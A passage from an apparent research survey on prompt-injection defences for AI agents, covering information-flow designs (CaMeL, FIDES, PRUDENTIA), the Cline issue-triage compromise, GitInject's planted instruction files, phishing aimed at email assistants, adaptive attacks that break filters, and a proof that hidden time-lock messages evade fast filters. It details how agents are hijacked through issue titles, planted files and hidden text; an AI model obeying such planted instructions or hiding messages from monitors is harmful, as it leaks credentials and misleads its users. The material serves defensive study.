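propose_label(412, kind)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags `report` with its source, a stranger's issue, and gives `kind` the same tag because the quarantined model derived it from the report. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might allow a stranger's text to determine a suggested label but not the recipient of an email. In the error-log example, the address would carry the stranger's tag, so the interpreter would block the email.

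The report can't add a line that publishes a release, because the privileged model finished the program before anyone read the report. But the report can influence which existing lines run. If the program posts one reply to bugs and another to questions, the stranger's wording determines which reply it posts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls this branch steering and permits it.

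The tags can also miss an influence of this kind. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if the report mentions lost data. If the report doesn't, the interpreter never runs the second assignment, so `urgent` keeps its trusted tag even though the stranger's text determined its value. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* acknowledges that its system inherits this fault from CaMeL's interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents, defines the stronger property a designer would want: changing untrusted data must not change any value that tests as trusted.

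### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible design from Microsoft called FIDES. The agent plans as it goes, instead of writing a complete program first, and software labels every message, variable and tool call. If $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, its label is the join of theirs:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

For integrity, joining a trusted label with an untrusted one gives an untrusted label, the same result as Biba's minimum. For confidentiality, a label lists who may read the data, and the join keeps only the people on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

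Before each tool call, ordinary code applies one or both of two policies. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Under the second policy, planted text can still cause the agent to send a message, but that message can't leak anything to the wrong person.

FIDES hides a tool result in a variable only if showing it would make the context less trusted. The agent can open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, as under the low-water mark. The agent can avoid most of this risk by asking the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. For instance, a user might ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The agent sees only the quarantined model's yes or no, which carries one bit of information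 and leaves no room for an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the guests into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The policy can make an exception for one-bit answers while still blocking decisions based on free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o for both models. They left out the restricted answers, which few of the benchmark's tasks need. They also removed cases the benchmark misjudged from the count of successful attacks. The table shows that count and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

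| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros come from the policy checks, since FIDES let 21 attacks through without them. The test design also contributed. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever the benchmark planted an attack in it, so no attack could arrive with a trusted label. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know which fields contained attacks. The count also excludes attacks that only changed the wording of a message the agent was allowed to send.

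Many of the lost tasks failed by design. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the variables or opened one it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks, and 8% more with GPT-4o.

CaMeL interferes more with harmless tasks. *AgentSys* tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.97% of harmless tasks, compared with 63.54% without a defence. With the defence proposed in *AgentSys*, the agent completed 64.36% and 0.78% of attacks succeeded. This comparison comes from a competing team using a small model, but Choi and colleagues found a similar loss for CaMeL's strict mode with the much stronger GPT-5.2 in the agent data injection tests described earlier.

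### ARGUS and PROVISO

Both CaMeL and FIDES have trouble when the untrusted text contains the task, such as when a user asks the agent to do what Alice requested in her email. Weng and colleagues built ARGUS for this situation. It lets the agent use such text as evidence and checks every action that would change something.

ARGUS keeps a graph that links each document and action to whatever led to it. When a document arrives, a language model divides it into passages and marks each one as benign or anomalous. In an electricity bill, the amount due would be benign and an added request to email someone would be anomalous. When the agent proposes a payment, ARGUS traces the amount and the account back to the passages that support them. If any of those passages is anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same payment. It also compares the action with limits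 taken from the user's request. If a check fails, ARGUS blocks the action and gives the agent a hint about what to verify before trying again.

In a test with GPT-4o-mini on 320 attacks matched to the surrounding documents, ARGUS reduced successful attacks from 28.8% to 3.8%. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 92.5% to 87.5% and used 24% more tokens than the unprotected agent. Marking the passages mattered most, since 25.0% of attacks succeeded without it. The people who wrote the attacks then revised them after seeing the full design and the reasons for each rejection, and 5.9% of the revised attacks succeeded. Each revised attack had only one scored attempt, so a persistent attacker might do better.

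ARGUS relies on language models for its checks, the arrangement O'Reilly's piece warns against. ARGUS handles tasks that CaMeL can't, but it offers no guarantee.

*PROVISO* replaces the fixed rules with a small neural network that learns from the results of past actions. It separates trusted observations, which come from the user and the people who deployed the agent, from everything the agent has read since. Anything the agent writes after reading outside text also counts as outside text. The network compares the proposed action with an alternative. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B and the invoice names account C, the alternative might be to pay B or to refuse. This comparison lets the system finish the task safely when it can, instead of only blocking the bad payment.

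On AgentDojo, 0.28% of attacks succeeded against *PROVISO*, compared with 3.46% for SecAlign, the training method described earlier. PROVISO completed 85 of the 97 harmless tasks, one fewer than SecAlign. For this test, software ran both alternatives in a copy of the environment before choosing one, which is possible in a benchmark but hard with a real bank or mailbox. PROVISO also needs labelled examples from each setting where it will run, and nobody has tested it against attackers who know how it works.

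### Limits on a whole session

A designer can also limit the agent's powers for an entire session without tracking individual values. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent.

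The rule is easy to apply because a designer can check it before the agent runs. A maintenance agent that reads strangers' reports, holds the key for signing releases and can publish them has all three properties. Taking away the key leaves two. However, the rule is too coarse to use alone, because an agent with no private data could still obey a planted instruction to close every open bug report.

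GitHub's *Under the hood* describes controls that deal with both problems. The agent runs in a container without passwords or access tokens, and a separate program adds the credentials to its requests. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach. The agent can read from GitHub but cannot write to it directly, so it adds proposed changes to a queue. After the agent finishes, ordinary software checks the queue against the maintainers' list of permitted changes, enforces a maximum number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses.

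Combining this queue with Biba's low-water mark gives the maintenance agent a workable set of limits. In this example, the maintainer asks the agent to look into the stranger's report, so the agent starts at "approved". Its level drops to "none" when it opens the report.

| Proposed action | Before reading the report | After reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest an ordinary label | Allowed | Allowed |
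| Post a comment | Allowed | Allowed, once software has removed links |
| Propose a change to the code | Allowed, up to three per run | The same, and a maintainer must review it |
| Add the label that marks a report as approved | Refused | Refused |
| Publish a release | Allowed if the maintainer asked for it | Refused |

Suppose the report contains an instruction to publish a new release with the stranger's patch, and the model tries to follow it. Software blocks the call because the agent's level is now too low. The agent can still label the report as a bug, which may well be correct. If the maintainer wants a release, they can start a new session that doesn't include the report.

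The approval label is out of reach in both columns because it would raise the report's own level.

### Where admission is still needed

Even if a fooled agent can do so little, a project still has reasons to check senders and filter reports. One is that false information can spoil an action the agent is allowed to take. A stranger could invent an error log that makes a serious security flaw look like a duplicate of an old bug. The agent then suggests the label "duplicate", and the maintainers may never look at the report. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in FIDES, where an instruction in one email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

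Defenders of this approach reply that software can check many facts against a better source. O'Reilly's piece gives the example of an email requesting payment of someone's balance. A model may extract the amount, but ordinary code should compare it with the balance in the company's own records. Similarly, the maintenance agent could run the stranger's steps on an isolated test machine to see whether the program crashes. Some judgements, such as whether an email is a scam, can't be checked this way. For those, the piece recommends reversible actions, with human review when the stakes are high.

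Labels also tend to spread. One untrusted sentence makes a whole summary untrusted, along with everything the agent derives from it. After a few steps, the policy may block most of what the user wants. Quarantined models slow this down, but they can't help when the agent has to read the text to know what to do.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that the usual comparison is unfair because benchmarks let the unprotected agent act freely, while working agents already ask a person before most consequential actions. They therefore counted the tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks alone. Adding labels, so that it asked only when a policy check failed, raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Their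 own agent, PRUDENTIA, which knows the policies in advance and must justify opening a variable before doing so, reached 59.1%.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which makes the text trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o4-mini, this and the other changes cut the number of approvals from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. But endorsing an email admits everything in it, so if the user overlooks an eleventh job that an attacker added, the agent will carry it out with full authority. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that users decide correctly, though they warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

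A labelling system also depends on checks at the ingress, because software has to give each item its first label when it arrives. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can use DMARC to authenticate a sender's address, which would justify a trusted label for that field. If the project accepts a forged build-failure webhook and labels it as trusted, every later check will treat it as genuine. FIDES and PRUDENTIA also treat their tool descriptions as trusted, so they offer no protection if an attacker has altered one. The system therefore still has to check the sender, but the check can assign a level of trust instead of accepting or refusing the input.

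Limiting an agent's actions doesn't reduce the cost of reading its input, either. The project still pays for every run that a junk report starts, even when the agent can only suggest labels. GitHub's cap on changes spares maintainers some of the resulting clutter, but to protect the budget, the software has to refuse or delay extra reports before a model reads them.

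## Does an approved sender make the input safe?

An owner can leave an agent open to everyone, or install a sender check that outsiders can bypass. Even a working check can admit hostile text, because an approved sender may pass on something a stranger wrote. Developers have fixed most of the missing and faulty checks found since December 2025 with small changes, but better sender checks do much less to stop hostile text that comes through an approved sender.

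### The agent that anyone could start

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent that sorted new issues on GitHub, much like the one in the maintenance example. Khan (2026) describes the setup in *Clinejection*. The agent ran on Claude Code Action, Anthropic's software for running Claude Code inside GitHub Actions. By default, only people with write access to a project can start the agent, but Cline's maintainers changed a setting so that any GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. They also allowed the agent to run shell commands, and their workflow copied the issue's title straight into the prompt.

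Earlier the same month, Daelman had called this setting extremely dangerous in *PromptPwnd*. In tests at the security firm Aikido, an outsider who could start such a workflow could almost always make it leak a privileged access token. This happened even when the agent fetched the issue's text with its own tools, so giving the agent only the issue's number would probably not have protected Cline.

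Admitting every account is reasonable only if a hijacked agent can do little harm, and Cline's workflow seemed to meet that condition. It could read the code and edit issues, but it couldn't change the code and had no publishing credentials. However, GitHub lets workflows on a project's main branch share a cache of reusable files. Willison (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that the sorting workflow and the nightly release workflow used the same name for their cached software packages. Someone who controlled the sorting agent could replace those packages, and the release workflow, which had the publishing credentials, would then run the replacements. GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a cached file, but it deletes the least recently used files once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, so an attacker could remove the genuine packages by filling the cache.

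Cline's credentials for publishing nightly test versions could also publish ordinary releases. Two of the three registries Cline used tie a credential to the publisher. The third ties it to a package, and Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried to reach the company three more times, and published his findings on 9 February. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) acknowledges that the company did not act on the report until Khan published, and says it then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

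### From the flaw to the tampered package

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It also installed OpenClaw, which users hadn't asked for. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. StepSecurity, a firm that monitors software packages, recorded about 4,000 downloads of the tampered version.

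Rizwan confirms that this person used an npm token that the flaw had exposed. Cline had meant to revoke the token on 9 February but deleted the wrong one. Its staff then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. Rizwan doesn't say who took the token or when. Khan says only that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw.

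The best evidence connecting the two events comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account with a name resembling GitHub's own automation opened the issue on Cline's project on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published, and closed it about five minutes later. The issue's title contained an instruction that closely resembled tests Khan had run in a copy of Cline's project. Khan confirmed that this copy had been public but denied that the account was his.

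Khan had separately found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by a cache-tampering tool he had published. On 10 February, an anonymous emailer told him they had working credentials for Cline's npm package and for OpenVSX, another registry Cline used. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its old credentials.

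This sequence makes it likely that someone stole the token through the sorting agent before Khan's article appeared, so the article probably didn't cause the theft. Bargury is highly confident that the account behind the January issue also published the package. But the attacker deleted the scripts, and none of these reports records the token leaving the release workflow. The thief could also have given the token to someone else. The Hacker News (2026) presents the whole chain as established, which goes further than the evidence.

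Two admission decisions failed. The sorting agent accepted instructions from a stranger, and npm later accepted a genuine token from the wrong person. Plate (2026), a researcher at Endor Labs, notes that the long-lived token let the attacker bypass the trusted publishing process Cline had already set up. Like a webhook's secret, such a token doesn't prove who is using it.

Cline has since removed the sorting agent and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell. It no longer uses the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm only through GitHub Actions, without long-lived tokens, and each version carries a signed record of the workflow run and the code it came from. When staff revoke a credential, they must now test the credential itself.

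People disagree about how serious the incident was. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates it as low severity because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker changed nothing else in the package. Plate also considers the impact low, and The Hacker News quotes him as saying that the package did not start OpenClaw's background service. StepSecurity warned that OpenClaw installs itself as a service that survives a restart. Bargury objects to the low rating. The rating describes the damage done, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

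### Anthropic's open example

Cline's setting also appeared in an example that Anthropic supplied for sorting issues. RyotaK (2026) reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* that many projects inherited the problem from this example. According to a comment in the example, the setting was necessary if people without write access create issues. In its security documentation, Anthropic called the setting risky and reserved it for workflows with very limited permissions, such as those that only label issues.

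RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that even this permission was too broad, because a token that can label issues can also edit or delete other people's issues. The agent posted a summary of its work on a public page, and an outsider could make the agent include the token in that summary. The outsider could then alter a trusted user's issue before another, more powerful agent read it.

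Anthropic kept the setting but reduced what an outsider could do with it. It turned off the public summaries by default, made the agent ignore issues and comments edited after the event that started it, and removed secrets from the environment of the commands the agent runs. Microsoft then found that the last change covered shell commands but not the agent's file-reading tool, which could still reach the workflow's Anthropic API key. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May 2026. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, still advises against admitting every user.

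### The "[bot]" bypass

RyotaK also found a flaw that affected projects that had kept the default restriction. The permission check was supposed to admit only people who could write to the project, but it had an exception for automated accounts. Any account whose name ended in "[bot]" passed the check, regardless of its permissions.

GitHub adds that ending to the names of GitHub Apps, programs that act through GitHub's interface. The exception relied on the assumption that a project's administrators had installed any app that appeared there. But anyone can register an app, and an app can open issues on any public project without being installed on it. The check correctly identified the sender as an app but treated that as permission to start the agent, which was a mistake.

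An attacker could therefore register an app and use it to open an issue with a hidden instruction. Claude Code Action had two modes. The one that responds to mentions of Claude also checked that the sender was a person, but the one for automatic tasks did not. Anthropic used the automatic mode in Claude Code Action's own repository, so RyotaK concluded that an attacker could have changed the code there and reached every project that depended on it.

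RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by checking for a human sender in both modes. Anthropic rated the reported vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for later bypasses. GMO Flatt Security published the details on 1 June.

### An empty list that admitted everyone

OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) describes a fault that affected OpenClaw installations with an optional plugin for BlueBubbles, which connects other devices to Apple's iMessage. The owner could restrict direct messages with pairing or an allowlist, but if the list of permitted senders was empty, neither restriction worked and strangers could message the agent.

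An empty allowlist should mean that nobody may write. Code can easily treat it as meaning that the owner has set no restriction, as in this invented Python example:

```
if allowlist and sender not in allowlist:
    refuse(message)
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so the condition fails and the program never refuses the message. Removing "allowlist and" fixes this, because no sender is in an empty list. Engineers say that a check like the original one "fails open", meaning that it admits the input when information is missing.

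The fault is a problem for a system that uses pairing, because the list may well be empty until the owner approves someone. A test with one approved sender and one stranger wouldn't reveal the fault, since the list wouldn't be empty. OpenClaw's developers fixed the plugin in version 2026.2.22. OSV lists the fault as medium severity (6.3), although the damage in any one installation would depend on what the agent was allowed to do.

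### Trusted files that outsiders wrote

Coding agents usually load a file of project instructions before they start work. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, and agents from OpenAI and Google have their own versions. Maintainers use these files to explain how the project is built and tested, so the agent's software prompts the model to follow them.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outsider can supply this file by including it in a pull request. The workflow downloads the proposed version of the project, and the agent's software loads the outsider's file as though the maintainers had written it. The software trusts the file because of its name and location, which don't show who wrote it.

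The researchers tested agents in real GitHub workflows. For each test, their program creates a temporary project and opens an issue, comment or pull request containing the attack. It lets the workflow run, examines the result and deletes the project. Ordinary code checks for visible effects, such as a token posted in a comment. A language model judges the results of attacks that try to make a code reviewer miss a flaw, and the researchers checked its verdicts themselves.

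The researchers tried 11 attacks on five workflows built with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded against at least one model. The table compares two ways of delivering an attack and excludes attacks that only run up the owner's bill.

| Model | Successful attacks through the text of an issue or pull request | Successful attacks through a planted instruction file |
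|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but seven followed both planted files. In one test, a planted file contained a claim that another team would review a certain kind of security flaw. After reading it, Claude left out of its review a real flaw that it had reported when the file was absent.

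Isbarov and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish a planted file from one the owner wrote. A model can't tell who wrote a file, but it may be able to judge the instructions in it, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each rejected both planted files. Two attacks per model are too few to show how reliable that judgement is, and the study did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Each test ran five times. On GitHub, all five runs gave the same result, but five failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 43.4% per attempt. The results for Google's agent also depend partly on the setup, because the researchers changed its trigger so that workflows started by outsiders could use the project's secrets. Google documents this option but warns about its security.

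These live tests also cast doubt on simulated ones. The researchers rebuilt 69 test cases in three simulators, including AgentDojo, the source of many published success rates for filters and trained models. In AgentDojo, 10 of the 14 attacks that had worked on GitHub failed because the simulated computer lacked the files and stored credentials they used. AgentDojo wasn't designed to imitate GitHub's machines, so this doesn't show that it is equally inaccurate for email or banking.

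### Hostile text from GitHub and internal email

An outsider's words can also reach an agent through a service that the owner has good reason to trust. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University confirmed that it worked against Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent.

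According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, outsiders could place instructions in pull request titles, issue text and comments. Checking the signature on the GitHub event would not have prevented the attack, because GitHub had sent the event. The stolen keys and tokens also left through GitHub, so the attacker needed no server, and a firewall that allowed the agent to reach GitHub would not have blocked the theft.

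Email can give the same false reassurance. On 7 October 2026, the security firm Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both people and the AI assistants that summarise their email. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the sample message looked like internal correspondence. It had the same "From" and "To" address, used a public-sector body's domain and carried a trusted spam score. These features helped it pass reputation-based filters.

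The message contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the assistant followed them, its summary could present the message as genuine or urgent, and the user might then open the attachment. The report doesn't say how widespread the campaign was or whether any assistant followed the instructions.

It also doesn't say whether the attackers forged the address or took over a real mailbox, which need different fixes. A strict DMARC check can stop a forged address, but mail from a hijacked mailbox passes because the organisation's own servers send it. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before an assistant reads a message and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. Both measures still help when the sender's address is genuine.

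### What ordinary repairs can fix

Someone who favours sender checks can reply that most of these cases involve ordinary bugs. Cline left its agent open, Anthropic trusted every app, and OpenClaw's plugin mishandled an empty list. Programmers have always made such mistakes, and none of the repairs required a better language model. Isbarov and colleagues offer some support for this reply. Their baseline agents completed all five harmless reviews but fell to all nine attacks that arrived by pull request. They then added defences:

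| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't store GitHub's token with the downloaded code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three of the above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Accept only pull requests from trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
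| All four of the above | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Filtering by author was the only defence that by itself stopped every attack. But all nine attacks came from people outside the trusted list, so this result was almost guaranteed. The test doesn't show what happens when a trusted author submits hostile text or when a planted file is already in the project.

The reply is convincing for the "[bot]" exception and the empty allowlist. In both cases, the owner wanted to keep strangers out and the software failed to do it. The developers closed those particular routes by correcting the code. Owners still need to install the fix. They also need to revoke the right credential, which Cline failed to do.

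An open trigger is harder to call a bug, because an agent that sorts reports has to read those from strangers. Closing the trigger would have stopped the attack on Cline, but it would also have stopped the agent from sorting most of the reports. The owner can keep the trigger open if the agent has few powers. Checking those powers takes more than reading a list of permissions, since Cline's list looked modest and an attacker could still use the cache to reach the publishing credentials.

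For some text passed on by trusted sources, an ordinary fix is to check the author of each item as well as the sender of the event. A workflow could load its instruction file from the project's main version, where a maintainer has accepted it, and treat any file in a pull request as material to review. GitHub's integrity filtering applies the same idea to issues and comments. But the software must identify every file that an agent treats as instructions, and that set keeps growing. Isbarov and colleagues note that Google's agent also loads commands from TOML files, which a filter that checks only Markdown would miss.

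Checking authors can't help when the agent needs the stranger's text. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider would start. The attack fails if the maintainer refuses, but if they approve, the agent reads the same text with the same powers as before. Even if the maintainer in the example is who they claim to be and the software correctly labels the bug report as a stranger's work, the agent still has to run the stranger's steps to reproduce the crash, and it can't tell from either fact whether those steps are safe.

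## Can a content filter hold against an attacker who adapts?

If a filter removes the hidden request from the stranger's bug report, the stranger can reword it and open another report. Published detection rates rarely account for this. PromptArmor stopped every attack in its developers' main test. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector that flags only 1.35% of harmless web pages in HTML form. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, is 98.3%.

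Critics accept such figures but say they describe only attacks that existed before the test began. Some benchmark papers state this limit. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), for example, the attacker uses six fixed types of attack, gets no feedback from the detector and never revises the text.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who learns

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who do get feedback. The defences were meant to stop prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get harmful output). Four were filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Three changed the wording of the prompt, three trained the model, and two relied on information the attacker wasn't supposed to have.

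For most of the prompt-injection defences, the researchers used an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A language model proposed eight versions of the planted text at a time. Software ran each version against the defended agent, and a second model graded the outcome from 1 to 10. The first model then received some of the earlier versions, with the agent's responses, to improve on them. The search could try up to 800 times per scenario. When the defence was a filter, the program also received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

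The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The median counts only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median attempts to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 58.8% |
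| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time and resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks with it. The other kinds of defence did no better. With the same model, Spotlighting's failure rate rose from 28% under the fixed attack to 99% under the search, and the attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested.

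The successful texts often presented the attacker's action as a routine part of the user's task, such as a record the office required. A detector that sees such a sentence out of context can't flag it without also flagging many genuine office messages.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge had at least one successful attacker. Together, the contestants succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the program attempted, compared with 69% for the program.

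These attackers had advantages that a stranger on GitHub may lack. The program received the filter's scores, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker generous resources to test whether a defence could be broken, rather than how much work it would take. Their results show that a low failure rate on fixed attacks is poor evidence of security, but not how often a typical attacker would succeed.

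### Later tests and stronger filters

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a partial replication, found a smaller effect. It averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. With the small model Qwen3-4B, this average rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard and two other defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases selected for their vulnerability, so these rates don't apply to attacks in general.

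Chen and colleagues tested their own detector in the same way. They started with injections from their benchmark, most of which came from live websites, and used a program to revise each one over up to 64 attempts. Without a filter, the original texts succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. After revision, their success rate ranged from 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 95.4% against Kimi K2.

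They then placed the detector in front of an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.5% of the original injections. When the attacker had eight attempts, the detector lowered the success rate from 78.9% to 60.4%. With 64 attempts, it lowered the rate from 93.6% to 84.2%. The detector was useful against an attacker who stopped early, but most of its benefit disappeared as the attempts continued.

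*MINE*, the filter that keeps only evidence relevant to the user's question, has better results. In its test, the attacker knew the whole algorithm and placed two on-topic passages at opposite ends of each document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on a version with longer documents. But the test used a single planned attack, so it doesn't show how *MINE* would perform against someone who learns from each failure.

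One kind of filter did withstand a long adaptive attack, though it checked the model's output instead of its input. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets it had been given. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Recognising a known secret in a reply is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar bug report contains a hostile request.

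The most recent evidence is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026). It reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail less than 1% of the time on attacks carried over from Gray Swan's human competition. The researchers then attacked several models with 16 cooperating AI agents, which shared notes and could make 320 attempts in total. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack, another copy of the same model resisted in only 66 of 100 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10.

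The attacker's goal in these scenarios was usually harmless, such as adding an unrelated entry to a health log, so a model trained to refuse dangerous actions might have resisted better if the goal had been dangerous. The researchers had also switched off Google's external defences. They ran only one small test with those defences on, against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash and with a weaker attacking model. The attack succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, but 25 attempts are too few to show whether the filters would hold against the full swarm.

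### When the filter has less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no fast filter can work for every possible model, so even a better filter might not close the gap. The proof relies on the idea that a model with more computing power than the filter can read messages that the filter can't.

It uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, then chooses a number $r$ and a number of steps $t$. The solution is

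$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Anyone who knows only $n$ has to start with $r$ and square it $t$ times, keeping the remainder after division by $n$ each time. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The creator can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

For example, let $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, so that $n = 77$. The creator divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $6 \times 10 = 60$, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4 = 16$. Everyone else has to square ten times to reach 16. With much larger numbers, the shortcut is still fast, while the full calculation can take as long as the creator wants.

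The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with a key derived from the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction can be written as a string of bits that looks random. A program that generates ordinary prompts uses random bits to choose its words. If "crashes" and "stops" are equally likely at some point in a sentence, the choice between them can carry one bit. The attacker replaces the random bits with the hidden string, and the resulting prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and decrypts the instruction. A filter that can't solve the puzzle detects nothing unusual.

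The theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts varied enough to hide a message. For each such source, there is a language model and a source of hostile prompts for which no filter significantly faster than the model can tell hostile prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. The filter can't inspect the model's internals, and it must accept nearly all innocent prompts, which rules out blocking everything.

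This theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues respond that such a filter would need enough computing power to replace the model, and that someone would still have to make sure the filter was safe. They also prove versions in which a more powerful filter fails, but these require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker uses.

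The model in the proof is designed to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions in them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but note that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks. The theorem doesn't show that Claude or GPT would decode such a message, or that anyone is sending one. It also doesn't limit how well a filter can do on ordinary traffic, where one could still stop 99% of the hostile emails a company receives.

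### The Manus email

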